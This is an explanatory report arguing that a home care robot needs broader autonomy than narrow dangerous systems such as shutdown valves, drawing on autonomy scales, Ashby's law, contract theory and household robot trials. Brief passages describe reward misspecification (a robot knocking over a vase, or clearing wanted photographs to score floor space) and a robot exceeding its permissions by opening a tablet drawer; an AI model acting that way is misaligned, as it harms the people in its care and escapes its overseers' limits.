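# Why benign deployment settings may demand more AI autonomy than dangerous ones

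## The claim and the terms it depends on

A machine whose purpose is to help, and whose typical mistake does very little harm, may need more autonomy than a machine that does one dangerous thing under fixed rules. In robotics and artificial intelligence, a system's autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out actions without a person directing them. The claim about helpful machines is less familiar than the usual assumption that danger and autonomy go together, so that the more harm a machine could do, the more it matters how much it decides for itself. Much of the public argument about autonomy concerns machines that can kill, such as weapons, driverless cars and industrial plant.

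In the care of older and disabled people, "autonomy" can also mean personal autonomy, a person's freedom to run her own life. A robot can become more autonomous while the person it looks after gains personal autonomy, loses some, or notices no difference.

Two jobs illustrate the contrast. In the first, a woman tells a home robot to "look after my mother this afternoon" and goes to work. Her mother has mild dementia. The robot can move around the flat, talk, fetch things and make phone calls. The instruction doesn't cover what to do if the mother refuses lunch, sets off to catch a bus to a house she sold years ago, or lets in a man who says he has come about the boiler.

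In the second job, an automatic valve shuts a line in a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller closes the valve if the reading passes a limit that engineers chose when they designed the plant. People may die if the valve sticks open, but the engineers made all the decisions about when it should close before the plant started up.

### The argument in numbered steps

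- P1. Household help is an open-ended task: nobody can list its situations and correct responses in advance.
- P2. Engineers and institutions have turned many dangerous jobs into narrow tasks, whose situations and correct responses they can largely list in advance.
- P3. Where nobody can list the responses in advance, either a person or the system must decide on the spot.
- P4. Homes seldom have a qualified person free to do so.
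- C1. So a useful home system needs more autonomy than many systems that do dangerous jobs.
- P5. Autonomy adds risk that the label "benign" hides.
- C2. So oversight and risk tiers should take required autonomy into account as well as stakes.

In this report, the stakes of a job are the worst harm a single error can do. A benign setting is one where the purpose is to help and a typical error does little harm. The total harm from all errors in such a setting can be small or large. A risk tier is a class of systems that must meet the same safety duties.

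P1, P2 and P4 are claims of fact, and each could hold for some homes and some plants but not others. P2 is qualified by the word "many". The roboticist Ronald Arkin's idea of "bounded morality", on which a military robot meets only a narrow set of situations, is a version of P2, but a firefighter's job is also dangerous and nobody has made it narrow. A home with a trained carer in the next room is an exception to P4. C1 therefore compares kinds of job, and a single dangerous job that demands enormous autonomy does not refute it, though enough such jobs would make it uninteresting.

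P3 is almost a logical truth, but it omits the possibility that nobody decides and the system falls back on a default. Many shutdown valves, for example, have a spring that closes them if the power or the control signal fails, because closed is their safe position. A care robot has no such position. It should stand still if it is carrying a hot drink and the mother steps in front of it, but not if she is walking out of the front door in January. Phoning the daughter is a better default, but that puts a person back in charge, and under P4 she may not be free. The argument therefore needs a condition missing from the numbered steps, that no single default is safe in all the situations the job involves.

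C2 does not follow from C1 alone. Someone could grant that the care robot needs a good deal of autonomy but reply that its errors are too trivial to matter. P5 is needed to answer this objection. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) provide part of the answer in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, where they point out that a developer can raise a system's autonomy only by reducing how often, or how strongly, people direct and check it. This reduction is a way autonomy could add risk in any setting, including a kitchen. But whether P5 holds depends on how large the added risk is, which their point does not establish.

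### Required, permitted and exercised autonomy

"This robot has a lot of autonomy" can mean at least three things. Required autonomy is the least autonomy a system needs to do a given job usefully in a given setting. Permitted autonomy is what the owner, the developer or the law allows the system to do without asking. Exercised autonomy is what the system does without a person's involvement.

In the daughter's flat, the autonomy the job requires can differ from the autonomy the robot is permitted and the autonomy it exercises. The job requires the robot to get through an ordinary afternoon without ringing the daughter at work every ten minutes. The manufacturer may permit it to fetch and remind but forbid it to hand over tablets. The robot may exercise less autonomy than it is permitted, by asking about every cup of tea, or more, by opening the tablet drawer because the mother told it to.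 Danger is separate from all three, since the tablets are dangerous whether or not the robot has permission to touch them.

Capability is easy to confuse with all three. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), a paper on software agents (AI models with tools that let them act, for example by running code), defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which the agent's success rate clears a chosen threshold. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is a ceiling on what the system can do reliably, whereas required autonomy is a floor that the job sets. If one pretends for a moment that autonomy is a single number, a deployment is in good order when

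$$\text{required} \le \text{exercised} \le \text{permitted} \le \text{capable}.$$

Each way of breaking the chain causes a familiar kind of failure. When exercised autonomy falls below required autonomy, the robot is a nuisance and the daughter stops using it. When exercised autonomy exceeds permitted autonomy, the robot is doing things nobody authorised. When permitted autonomy exceeds what the robot is capable of, somebody has trusted it with more than it can handle. When the job requires more autonomy than the robot is capable of, changing the permissions won't help. The seller must then supply a person, for instance through teleoperation (control of the robot by a person at a distance), or sell the robot for a smaller job.

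The argument from P1 to C1 concerns only how much autonomy a setting requires. It is not a reason to permit more autonomy, so a reader could accept all of it and still conclude that nobody should sell care robots.

### Breadth, independence and authority

Three parts of autonomy matter here, and the claim looks much more plausible for some than for others. Breadth is how many kinds of situation the system must make decisions about. Independence is how long and how often it acts without a person's input. Authority is how consequential or irreversible its available actions are.

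Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw similar distinctions. They describe AI agents on four scales: autonomy (the capacity to act without external direction), efficacy (causal impact on the environment), goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is close to independence, efficacy to authority, and generality to breadth. Their efficacy scale combines how much an agent can do within its environment with how consequential that environment is, from simulated, through "mediated" (where the agent can act on the world only through people), to physical. An agent with tightly limited powers in a physical space gets the same score as one with considerably greater powers that works through people.

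The table gives rough ratings of five systems. These ratings are judgements, and someone who knows the devices well might change one by a step.

| System | Breadth | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Low: route, obstacles, when to recharge | High: runs on a schedule, often in an empty home | Very low: a missed patch, a tangled cable |
| Implanted defibrillator | Very low: which heart rhythms call for treatment | Very high: years in the body, acting within seconds | Very high: an electric shock to the heart |
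| Teleoperated home humanoid | Low: the operator makes the decisions | Low: a person steers it throughout | Medium: whatever its arms can do, at the operator's choice |
| Care robot | High: meals, moods, visitors, falls, wandering | Medium to high: an afternoon, with occasional calls | Low to medium: depends on access to doors, tablets and money |
| Shutdown valve | Very low: one comparison with one limit | Very high: years without anyone directing it | High: one action, which halts the process |

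The claim is strongest on breadth, where the care robot ranks far ahead of everything else and the two devices that lives depend on rank last. An implanted defibrillator detects a small family of dangerous heart rhythms and treats them electrically. Cardiologists have time to debate its settings in advance, but nobody can work out beforehand how the care robot should handle the mother's afternoon.

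The claim is less clear when autonomy means independence. The valve and the defibrillator run for years with nobody directing them, while the care robot runs for an afternoon with a phone in reach. Taken literally, then, the claim is false here, because the dangerous devices are more independent. It still partly holds because people give up little by allowing that independence, since they made the decision long ago and the device repeats it. The thermostat is a stock example. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) uses it to separate autonomy from agency: a thermostat operates independently but cannot reason about goals. The robot vacuum is similar and, like many household machines, needs very little breadth. Cleaning a floor barely counts as the open-ended help that P1 is about.

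The claim is weakest for authority, where the usual ordering mostly holds. The defibrillator can shock a heart, while the care robot's mistakes are mostly as minor as fetching the wrong cardigan. Authority is also what the daughter can most easily reduce without making the robot useless, by locking away the tablets and keeping her bank card. But she can't remove it entirely, because a machine with arms, in a flat with a front door and a stove, can take consequential actions that nobody thought to list. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's point about physical environments matters in practice because the robot's breadth gives it some authority that nobody intended.

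Authority and stakes need separate names, as the valve example shows. Closing the valve is expensive and usually reversible. The catastrophe happens if the valve fails to close. A system with modest authority can have very high stakes if people depend on it to use that authority.

The teleoperated humanoid is a control case. It may have the same body as the care robot and face the same refused lunch in the same kitchen, but it needs almost no autonomy because a remote operator makes the decisions. An open-ended task therefore requires an autonomous machine only when no person is available to decide, which is why so much of the argument depends on P4.

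The version of C1 worth testing is narrower than the slogan. Useful help at home may require far more breadth than many dangerous jobs, but less independence than some of them and usually less authority.

### How engineers have graded autonomy

The best-known scale comes from work on a dangerous setting, the undersea environment. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers might share control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Some undersea jobs repeat exactly and suit fixed automation, but many differ each time, so the practical design was a semi-autonomous machine with a human supervisor. The report divides control between person and computer into ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at 3 it narrows them to a few, and at 4 it recommends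 one. At 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at 7, only if asked at 8, and only if it judges that it should at 9. At 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The ten levels track who has the final say on a single decision. The shutdown valve is at about level 7, because it closes and then an alarm sounds in the control room. The care robot's level depends on the decision, so within the same hour it might work at level 8 for a glass of water and level 5 for opening the door to a stranger. Research on care robots has adopted the middle of this scale. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* describes two arrangements. In the first, the user must explicitly agree before the robot acts. In the second,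 the robot announces what it is doing and continues unless the user objects. The first requires a lot of talking. The second may erode the user's personal autonomy, and it assumes that she will object when she should, but a user with mild dementia may stay silent without consenting.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale into four, for acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set the level of each separately. They intended the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They proposed judging a design first by how it affects the human operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

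Their four functions make the comparison between the two running examples more precise. The valve system is fully automatic on all four, though the third, choosing what to do, is trivial because the choice is always the same. The care robot has to be highly automated in acquiring and analysing information, since nobody else is in the flat to notice that the mother has gone quiet. Most of the dispute is about the third function. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Here it has made the daughter a supervisor, which is a second job she has to do at her desk.

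There are now many competing scales for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several and finds that some grade the range of tasks the agent can perform, some the role the agent plays, and some the role left to the user. The most developed scale based on the user's role comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement and names five levels after what the user does.

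As an operator (level 1), the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. As a collaborator (2), the user shares planning and tasks with the agent and can take over any part at any time. A consultant (3) gives preferences and feedback but may be unable to take control. An approver (4) hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. An observer (5) can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

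To show that the level of autonomy is a choice, Feng and colleagues imagine giving one agent, with a fixed model, tools and computer, a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. They then describe how the work would go at each of the five levels, with the agent's abilities unchanged. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, and the valve is an extreme case of this. An agent with many tools that keeps checking with its user has high agency and low autonomy.

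Autonomy can be a design choice, separate from capability and environment, even if a deployment setting demands a certain amount of it, because permitted autonomy differs from required autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe which levels a developer is free to choose, while C1 concerns what the job requires of people at each level. Their example makes that requirement easy to miss, because a person who wants an economics report is at the computer anyway and loses only time at level 1. A developer is equally free to set the care robot to level 1, but the daughter must then spend the afternoon operating it by phone. She is looking after her mother herself, using the robot as a tool, and the job the robot was meant to do is left undone.

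On which level suits which work, their advice runs in the claim's direction. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, where an agent's mistakes are costly and somebody must answer for them. Level 4 suits tasks with large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, where automation spares the user effort and errors do little damage. An afternoon with the mother fits the second description for most of its length. The reasoning is about tolerance, though: low stakes make high autonomy affordable. P1 to P4 say something stronger, that the job cannot do without it. (Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that would cap the level at which an agent may run.)

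Their proposed test measures the most autonomy an agent can handle, not the least a job requires. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. To find the least autonomy a job requires, one would instead start with the daughter approving everything and reduce her involvement step by step until she could get on with her own work.

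In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to assess the autonomy of AI agents from their code, without running it. They scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models, on five attributes, each at one of three levels. Two attributes concern impact: the actions the agent can take and the environment it can reach. The other three concern oversight: how the developer arranged the interactions between agents, how often a human can give input, and how much of the agents' activity people can observe. A few lines of code determine much of this. For example, one setting controls whether an agent asks for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never.

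Seven of the ten applications never consulted the user, and eight could run arbitrary code. But a high score on one attribute did not always come with a high score on the others. GPT-Academic had the highest score for both actions and environment but always consulted its user, so in the terms defined above it has wide authority and little independence. AutoTx had only middling scores for actions and environment but never consulted its user, so it has less authority and more independence. Averaging each application's scores would have made the two look alike.

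Three researchers did the scoring, and their overall agreement was decent, at 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed most on how the agents' interactions were arranged (0.67) and on human involvement (0.65). They agreed much less on which actions an application could take (0.30), partly because developers add their own tools. So authority, the part of autonomy that bears most directly on harm, was the hardest to judge from the code. The method also captures only the autonomy developers have permitted, and exercised autonomy has to be observed while the application runs.

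### What goes missing on a single ladder

Whether the valve or the care robot ranks as more autonomous on these scales depends on what each scale measures. Lassiter and Bent reproduce the OECD's four grades of "action autonomy", which run from a human who alone decides whether to act to a system that acts entirely without one. The valve belongs in the top grade and the care robot, with the daughter on the phone, a step or so lower. Feng and colleagues' levels give the same order, with the valve's engineers as observers. On a measure of task complexity, such as the one in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, the valve ranks at the bottom. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, adapted from the levels for self-driving cars, has as its lowest rung above zero a system that can do a single automated task, and as its highest a system that performs all tasks without oversight.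 The valve fits both rungs because it has only one task and performs it without oversight.

One person may say that benign settings demand more autonomy, and another may call this absurd because a shutdown valve is as autonomous as a machine can get. They may still agree about both machines, because the first measures autonomy by how many situations a machine must handle and the second by how little it involves humans. Definitions of robot autonomy in the care literature can also affect the answer. *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, a study of what such people want from a home robot, defines autonomy as the robot's capacity to decide its actions. By that definition, the valve is hardly autonomous. Some of the confusion has carried over into law. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a review of eleven governance frameworks for AI agents, lists a "levels-of-autonomy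 fallacy" among four recurring failures of definition.

The ladders also assume two parties. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the flat is the daughter, so all five of their roles are hers. The mother made no request, but the robot's decisions affect her lunch and her front door, and she may want to overrule it, as the participants in that study of home robots did. A care robot could be at level 4, with the daughter approving each consequential step from her office, and it would stay at level 4 whether or not the mother had a veto.

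## Why household tasks cannot be fully specified in advance

P1, the premise that household help is open-ended, combines two claims. Homes produce a great many situations that need different responses, and nobody could write all those responses down beforehand. The two claims need separate support, because even a very large number of responses can sometimes be written down in advance. For example, chess programmers have worked out the best move for every position with seven or fewer pieces. There are hundreds of trillions of these positions, but a machine can play any of them by looking up the move in a table, with no need for judgment.

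### How many responses a helper needs

The best-known argument about variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety concerns regulators. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady while disturbances push it about, so a thermostat is one and so is a carer. The law gives a minimum for how many different outcomes will occur:

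$$\text{kinds of outcome} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{kinds of disturbance}}{\text{kinds of response}}$$

The proof uses a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the resulting outcome in each cell. It assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. With 60 disturbances and 5 responses, the regulator must use some response for at least 12 disturbances, so there are at least 12 different outcomes. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, a notebook page on his work, calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory". In that form, variety is a logarithm, so dividing 60 by 5 becomes a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a constant for buffering, which is whatever damps disturbances before the regulator has to act.

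Suppose the daughter sorts everything that might come up in an afternoon into 60 kinds of disturbance, and the robot can respond in five ways (wait, talk, remind, fetch or phone). There will be at least 12 kinds of outcome, and suppose she would accept any of three. Each response can then bring at most three kinds of disturbance to an outcome she accepts, so the five responses can deal with at most 15 of the 60. The robot needs at least 20 responses to cover them all.

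It also has to tell the 60 apart. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* states a second form of the law, that the information available to a regulator limits how well it can select the appropriate action. From across the room, a woman dozing looks much like a woman who has had a small stroke. A robot that cannot distinguish them will do the same thing in both cases, however many responses it has.

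The proof depends mainly on the assumption about columns, which is often false. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Similarly, closing the shutdown valve can deal with different disturbances, such as a blocked outlet, a failed regulator upstream or an operator's mistake. Ashby's law requires many different responses only where no such catch-all response exists.

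The robot's closest thing to a catch-all response is to phone the daughter, which works because she can respond in far more ways than it can. Ashby's inequality holds for the robot and the daughter together, so it doesn't matter which of them supplies the variety. The law therefore gives a reason to want a wide range of responses from whoever looks after the mother, whether a person or a machine.

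### When a rule is worth writing

A list matching twenty responses to sixty situations would fit on a sheet of paper, so Ashby's law has no bearing on the second half of P1. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow studied a closely related problem in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He asked when lawmakers should decide what a law requires before people act, which makes it a rule, and when they should leave that decision to a court afterwards, which makes it a standard. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard.

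Rules cost more to make, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because somebody has to work out the answer in each case. Rules are therefore the better bargain for conduct that recurs often. If a rule takes $F$ more effort to write than a standard, and each case takes effort $s$ under the standard and $r$ under the rule, then the rule pays for itself once the number of cases $n$ satisfies

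$$n > \frac{F}{s - r}.$$

Suppose a rule for the robot takes the daughter an hour to think through and saves two minutes of deciding each time it applies. It must apply 30 times to make up for that hour. "Lunch is at half past twelve" will do so within weeks. But suppose there are also 200 odder situations, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising on a given afternoon. Any one of them comes up about once in three years, so a rule for it will never save the hour it took to think through. Yet if they arise independently, at least one will arise on 18% of afternoons, and a daughter who writes only the rules that save time overall will have left it undecided.

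A weakness in P1 is that a manufacturer can use the same rule in many homes. With a million robots in use, an event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given home each afternoon happens about a thousand times every afternoon, so a rule for it is immediately useful. This applies to any situation where the right response is the same everywhere, such as smoke coming from a pan. It doesn't apply to deciding whether to wake the mother from a nap, because that depends on how she slept and whether her son is coming at four, and experience from a million other households helps very little.

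Longer rules only partly solve the problem. Kaplow separates the question of how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers fix its content beforehand, and a rule of any length can cover too much or too little. For example, "Put everything on the floor in the basket" includes a cat lying on the floor but leaves out a mug on the arm of the sofa.

### Tidying one room

The daughter tells the robot to tidy the living room. There are newspapers by her mother's chair, a half-finished jigsaw on the table, and a mug with an inch of cold tea in it. Rows of old photographs cover part of the carpet. The sofa has an unopened letter from the hospital on it, and a crumpled tissue with a hearing aid inside.

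The daughter's instruction doesn't specify which of these things are out of place, where they belong, which are rubbish, how tidy the room has to be, or what to do if her mother says to leave it alone. The photographs are clutter by any simple rule about floors, but her mother has spent an hour sorting them and knows where each one is. The jigsaw should stay, unless they need the table for supper. Following a rule to throw away used tissues would mean throwing away the hearing aid wrapped in one. After that has happened once, the daughter will add "unwrap tissues first", but the new rule won't protect a ring left in a soap dish.

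She knows what to do about all of this, in the sense that she would get most of it right if she were in the room, but she can't write that knowledge down.

Household tasks need fewer instructions than the number of possible situations suggests, because most facts about an object don't interact. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the object is wet, broken or a visitor's, make 1,024 combinations, but the single rule "Nothing wet goes on the bookshelf" settles what to keep off the bookshelf in half of them. A list of rules fails when one fact reverses what another implies. For example, a three-week-old newspaper is rubbish unless it contains a friend's obituary.

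Household tasks also vary physically. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a post from a Californian maker of humanoid robots, explains that tidying a living room is hard because objects lie scattered unpredictably, furniture leaves narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape when handled. A robot could master all of that and still put the photographs in a box, because knowing what to leave alone is a separate ability from knowing how to pick things up. Most of the evidence from robots concerns picking things up.

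### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers met the same problem in contracts long before there were robots to instruct. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, which fixes what one party owes the other for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short because the parties can't foresee everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and some facts can't be observed or proved in court. Even an order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, since neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop.

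A reward function, which scores how good each of an AI system's actions is, has gaps for much the same reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier safety research, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then has to work in a room with a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract has no term about vases. She knows how to infer one from law, custom, her reputation and her own sense of guilt.

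A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes may knock over a vase in its path, and adding a penalty for breaking the vase doesn't fix the problem in general. If the boxes hold supplies for trauma patients and time is short, the robot should knock the vase over. If the patients believe that the vase is sacred, perhaps it shouldn't. Rewarding whatever is easy to measure doesn't help either. Economists have long warned that paying teachers by test scores draws effort away from teaching that the tests don't measure. Similarly, a robot scored on clear floor space would have reason to remove photographs that the household wants to keep. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They conjecture that any robust solution will need the system to draw on norms outside its own reward function.

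Economists who study contracts also reach a conclusion very close to P3. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody must have the authority to decide, and much of their work is about who that should be. People sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. The daughter does this when she says "ring me if anything comes up", which is sensible if she can answer the phone.

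However, contracts to run chemical plants have gaps too, so incompleteness alone can't distinguish the home from the plant. The difference must lie in how often the gaps matter, which the theory doesn't quantify.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robotics gives some indirect evidence. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, rated how well the best autonomous robot could do each of 14 tasks. It considered reliability, speed, cost and "transfer", meaning whether a robot can cope with objects and places absent from its training. Its February 2026 ratings were as follows.

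| Rating | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | | | Transporting a person in a building; delivering food |
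| Production deployment | Picking items of varying fragility and weight | | Manoeuvring underwater |

No household task had moved beyond the laboratory, while some navigation robots were already in commercial use in much harsher places, including one that inspects structures as deep as 300 metres under the sea. Rivière and Denain attribute this partly to how much precision a task requires. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. They also point out that a company can design a warehouse around its robots and keep it that way, whereas people at home buy new pans and move the furniture. They therefore name transfer as the main bottleneck and think it matters more in homes than in industry.

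An experiment by another robot developer, Physical Intelligence, gives a better idea of what transfer takes. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) describes a model for household robots and calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics. Physical Intelligence trained versions of the model with different parts of the data left out, including one version without the data from stationary robots that the company had placed in many other homes. In the company's tests, this data helped about three times as much with unfamiliar objects as with familiar kinds. Without it, the rate at which the robot followed instructions fell from 94% to 33% on unfamiliar objects and from 86% to 66% on familiar ones.

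In the largest test so far, in September 2026, Figure tried its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it had rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was "doing tasks without any new training". Figure did no new training for the homes or the objects in them, but it did train the model for the tasks. According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed Korean account of Figure's write-up, the company fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each of three chores, using data from other places, and then froze all three versions for the whole test.

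Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels haphazardly and pulled the bedding apart. Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. To find out what pretraining contributed, Figure ran the same trials with a model that had the same architecture and task data but had not been pretrained on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human activity.

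| Chore | What counted as success | With pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Beds | Pillows and duvet corners at the top, duvet spread flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

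(Figure's text gives the last percentage as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.) 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese technology report, adds that the evaluation was blind. It also reports that Helix 2.5, working in 30 unfamiliar homes with half as much task-specific data, matched the success rate that the previous model, Helix 02, had achieved at a single site. Helix 02 needed data from the site where it would work.

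The all-or-nothing scoring makes the robot look clumsier than it is. If each toy is an independent attempt, a 40% chance of collecting about 14 of them implies a success rate of roughly 94% per toy. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in the demonstration video, the robot missed its grasp on the last object and tried again from another angle without stopping for help. The same robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

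Figure had decided in advance what "tidy" meant. Every toy went in the basket, so the robot never had to consider whether a child wanted a toy castle left standing. Even so, Figure's scoring rules are long. They allow a minute per toy and three minutes per towel, grade a fold by the distance between its corners, and require the bedding to reach the top third of the bed. Figure could write all this down because it had chosen three chores in which the right result is much the same in every house. The rooms and objects in the test vary widely, but what the householder wants hardly changes.

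A demonstration from Stanford and Caltech came closer to an ordinary request. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) put GPT Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, in charge of a small humanoid robot in a kitchen the model had not seen before and had not been trained for. The robot first explored the room, and the model used the recordings to build a simulated copy for reference. The model could call on a fixed set of skills: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of one. After each action, it received the result and could change its plan.

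Someone then said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?", and asked the robot to throw out the bad carton as well. The medicine was out of sight, and the person hadn't said where it was. The model searched its stored images, found the right drawer, and had the robot open it, hand over the medicine, and throw out the carton. In another trial, the robot gathered the coffee bags from around the kitchen into one place and threw away the milk and juice that had gone off.

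This affects how to count responses in Ashby's formula. Five skills applied to ten objects or places make up to 50 actions, and three actions in a row make up to 125,000 plans. A general model can therefore add a good deal of breadth to a body with simple abilities. It can also fill in some of the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described as a research problem in 2018. Two requests in one kitchen show that this is possible, but not how often it works. Other gaps may be harder to fill. If the mother asked for her medicine in the same words, the right response would depend on whether she had already taken it.

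### What the trials reveal about the job

These success rates measure capability, not how much autonomy the job requires. Even if Helix 2.5 had succeeded in all 420 trials, the job would require the same autonomy because homes would be just as varied.

The methods are more informative than the scores. According to Rivière and Denain, every leading company working on the hardest household tasks starts from a broadly pretrained model. A company that could list the situations in a home and program a response to each would have a cheaper and more predictable product. None of the leaders is trying, which suggests that this is hard to do. But the same companies also use pretraining for complicated factory work, so some of the difficulty may come from handling objects in any setting.

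Figure's comparison has a similar ambiguity. A model that scores 8% in unfamiliar homes may do poorly because the homes are new or because it is bad at folding towels anywhere. Testing both models in a familiar room would separate the two explanations. Physical Intelligence did compare familiar with unfamiliar objects, so its smaller experiment is better evidence that novelty itself reduces performance. None of these experiments measures how often a household needs a judgement that nobody supplied in advance. To find out, researchers would have to follow carers through ordinary afternoons and count the decisions they could not have written down that morning.

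### Narrowing the job

People have automated housework for about a century without solving any of these problems, by building machines for smaller jobs. A dishwasher doesn't need to recognise a plate because it sprays everything inside a sealed box with hot water. This works on nearly any dish, much as closing the valve works for nearly any cause of high pressure. Robot vacuums and lawn mowers are a $10 billion market, and Rivière and Denain observe that they have become ubiquitous "despite limited and narrow capabilities".

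On this view, "look after my mother" is a bad product specification. The daughter could instead buy a pill dispenser that unlocks at noon, a stove that switches itself off, a front-door sensor and a pendant that detects falls. None of these needs much more breadth than the shutdown valve, and engineers can test each of them thoroughly.

The objection mostly succeeds for chores. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing the quality check. Helix 2.5 succeeded on 62% of loads of four, which implies about 89% per towel if each towel is an independent attempt. The two measures are not quite the same, but a family that wants clean towels would do better to use a laundry service than to wait for a humanoid robot.

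Narrowing the job, though, usually leaves the open-ended part to a person. Somebody has to scrape the plates, keep the good knives out of the dishwasher, notice that a pan needs soaking, and pick up the socks and cables before the vacuum starts. A busy family can do this with little trouble, but in the mother's flat there may be nobody who can.

The devices also leave gaps between them. The dispenser unlocks at noon even if the mother was sick at eleven. A vacuum steers round a woman lying on the floor as it would a chair leg. The door sensor and the pendant both end in a phone call, so every device the daughter adds can interrupt her at work, and she has to figure out from her desk what each alarm means. Four narrow machines can look after someone very well alongside an attentive person, but on their own they cover only the emergencies their designers thought of.

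The other way to narrow the job is to change the home. The daughter could make the flat easier for a machine to deal with by taking up the rugs, labelling the drawers and keeping the carpet clear. No one would mind some of these changes, and a loose rug is a hazard anyway. But keeping the carpet clear would stop her mother from spreading photographs over it to sort them, which was how she wanted to spend the afternoon.

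P1 is therefore false of housework in general, since much of it consists of narrow tasks or can be turned into them. P1 is much more plausible for jobs in which a machine replaces a person who would otherwise be there to notice things and decide what they mean. How much of an afternoon's care is like that varies between households. A mother who only forgets her tablets may need only the dispenser, but one who might set off in January to catch a bus needs a person or machine that can work out where she thinks she is going.

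## Which dangerous tasks are narrow and which are not

P2, the premise that people have turned many dangerous jobs into narrow tasks, is plausible partly because the people who run such jobs have a motive to narrow them that the daughter lacks. They often also have more control over the setting than she does.

### Why danger pays for rules

Kaplow's condition for when a rule is worth writing counts only the effort it saves. A rule can also prevent harm. Let $p$ be how much the rule lowers the chance of a serious mistake each time it applies, and $H$ the cost of that mistake. With everything measured in money, the rule is worth writing when

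$$n\,(s - r + pH) > F.$$

High stakes can justify a rule for an event that may never happen. Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure is expected once in a plant's life, a mistake in responding would cost £500 million, and deciding the response beforehand lowers the chance of that mistake by one percentage point. Deciding beforehand is then worth up to £5 million. A rule about lunch that prevents a £5 mistake one time in ten is worth 50p each time it applies.

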